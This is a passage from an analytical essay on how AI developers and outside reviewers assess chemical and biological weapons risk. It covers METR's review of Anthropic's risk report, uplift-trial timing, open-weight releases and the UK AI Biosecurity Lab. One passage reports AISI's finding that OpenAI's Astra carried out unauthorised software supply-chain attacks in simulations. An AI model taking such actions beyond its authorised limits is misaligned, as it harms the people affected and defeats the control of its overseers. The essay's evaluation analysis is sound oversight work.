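Some reporting has become fuller since then. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models, in addition to a system card for each new one. Its card for Opus 4.6 also includes a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure. This is close to one of STREAM's criteria, under which developers should report how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, though Anthropic may have added the section for other reasons.

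### Reviews by outsiders

A reviewer with inside access can do much more than a reader of system cards. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about its argument that the risk of AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The same kind of review could test a company's reasoning about misuse, though this disagreement wasn't about weapons.

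For chemical and biological weapons, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had to rely on public evidence. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but thought this conclusion depended too heavily on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that weak elicitation had understated the model's ability. In a task on designing RNA sequences, people had up to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people received two to ten times the resources the model did. Comparing them in dollars is crude, but Anthropic could answer the objection by showing how the model's score changes with a larger budget.

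Their main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these capabilities before release, although it had given third parties a near-final version of the model so they could examine other risks. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't repeat an expert's private judgement the way they can rerun a benchmark.

Even when outsiders test a model, the public may not learn the results until customers are already using it. Before launch, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model and far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised limits. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so both findings could be right. AISI tests leading models before release, so it may have told OpenAI about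 its results before it told the public.

Outsiders learn some facts only if the developer discloses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report. No test of the model or its filters would have revealed the gap, because the filters weren't running on these chats. Anthropic used another model to search the conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors.

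### Trials take months and releases take weeks

Uplift trials would make these decisions less dependent on judgement, but they take too long to fit the release schedule. In his post for METR, Righetti writes that a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

He proposes trials about every six months, each covering several models, to check the quick tests that developers run on every release. Suppose one trial found that models scoring 45% on some benchmark gave novices no measurable help, and the next found that models scoring 60% raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. The developer of a new model that scores 58% would then have reason to expect it to help novices, which the benchmark score alone couldn't show. But two trials wouldn't be enough to tell the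 developer where between 45% and 60% the help begins, or whether a model with different training would follow the same pattern.

The trial evidence would also always be somewhat old. If each trial took six months from start to publication and a new one started every six months, the latest results would be for models that had been available for at least six to twelve months. Righetti suggests that when evidence is needed constantly, researchers could keep recruiting participants and test models as they come out.

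He also advises companies not to wait for a positive trial before building safeguards. Filters against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started only after a worrying result would have to delay its release or release the model without them. Using filters early also gives the company time to reduce how often they block harmless requests. Anthropic gave a similar reason for protecting Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed the protection.

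### Releases that can't be recalled

Righetti's plan works only if the developer can reverse its decision. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse in that time is unlikely. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model if a trial shows that its decision was wrong, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed.

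Suppose the harm of 50 in the earlier example builds up evenly over five years. If a developer discovers its mistake after six months and adds effective safeguards, the total harm is 5. The harm may reach the full 50 if the developer has published the weights, so a trial that ends after release comes too late to help. A developer that plans to publish weights would have to wait for the trial to end before release, or rely on a worst-case test such as the further training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b.

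Precaution also sacrifices more when a model is downloadable. Because users can remove the safeguards, the safe choice is to keep the weights private, which removes much of the benefit to researchers and small companies. If this loss were 5 instead of 1, the break-even probability would be 10%. The developer would then publish a model that the test cleared, since its chance of being dangerous would be 3.1%, and withhold one that the test flagged. The test result, which was useless for the closed model, would now determine whether the developer releases the model. However, the test misses one dangerous model in five, and the developer could never correct that mistake after release.

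Withholding a model may not permanently stop others from gaining its abilities either. In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping such a tool private will mostly delay access to its abilities.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

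A public laboratory could run regular trials on its own schedule, but Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has announced other priorities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026), the lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement mentions research on resilience to biological risks, including those that AI enables, but no plan to evaluate AI models. Hindustan Times goes further than the government's account and describes preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon as one of the lab's two main aims.

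The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as computing, model credits and access to their models. If the lab started testing these companies' models, it would need firm rules to keep its funders from influencing the results.

For now, AISI still does the testing. Its chemical and biological team assesses models and shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments to inform deployment decisions. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same funding package includes an extra £120 million for AISI's testing and research. At Active Site's cost per trial, that would pay for more than 80 laboratory trials, but the money has to cover all of AISI's subjects, and the government hasn't said that any of it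 is for trials.
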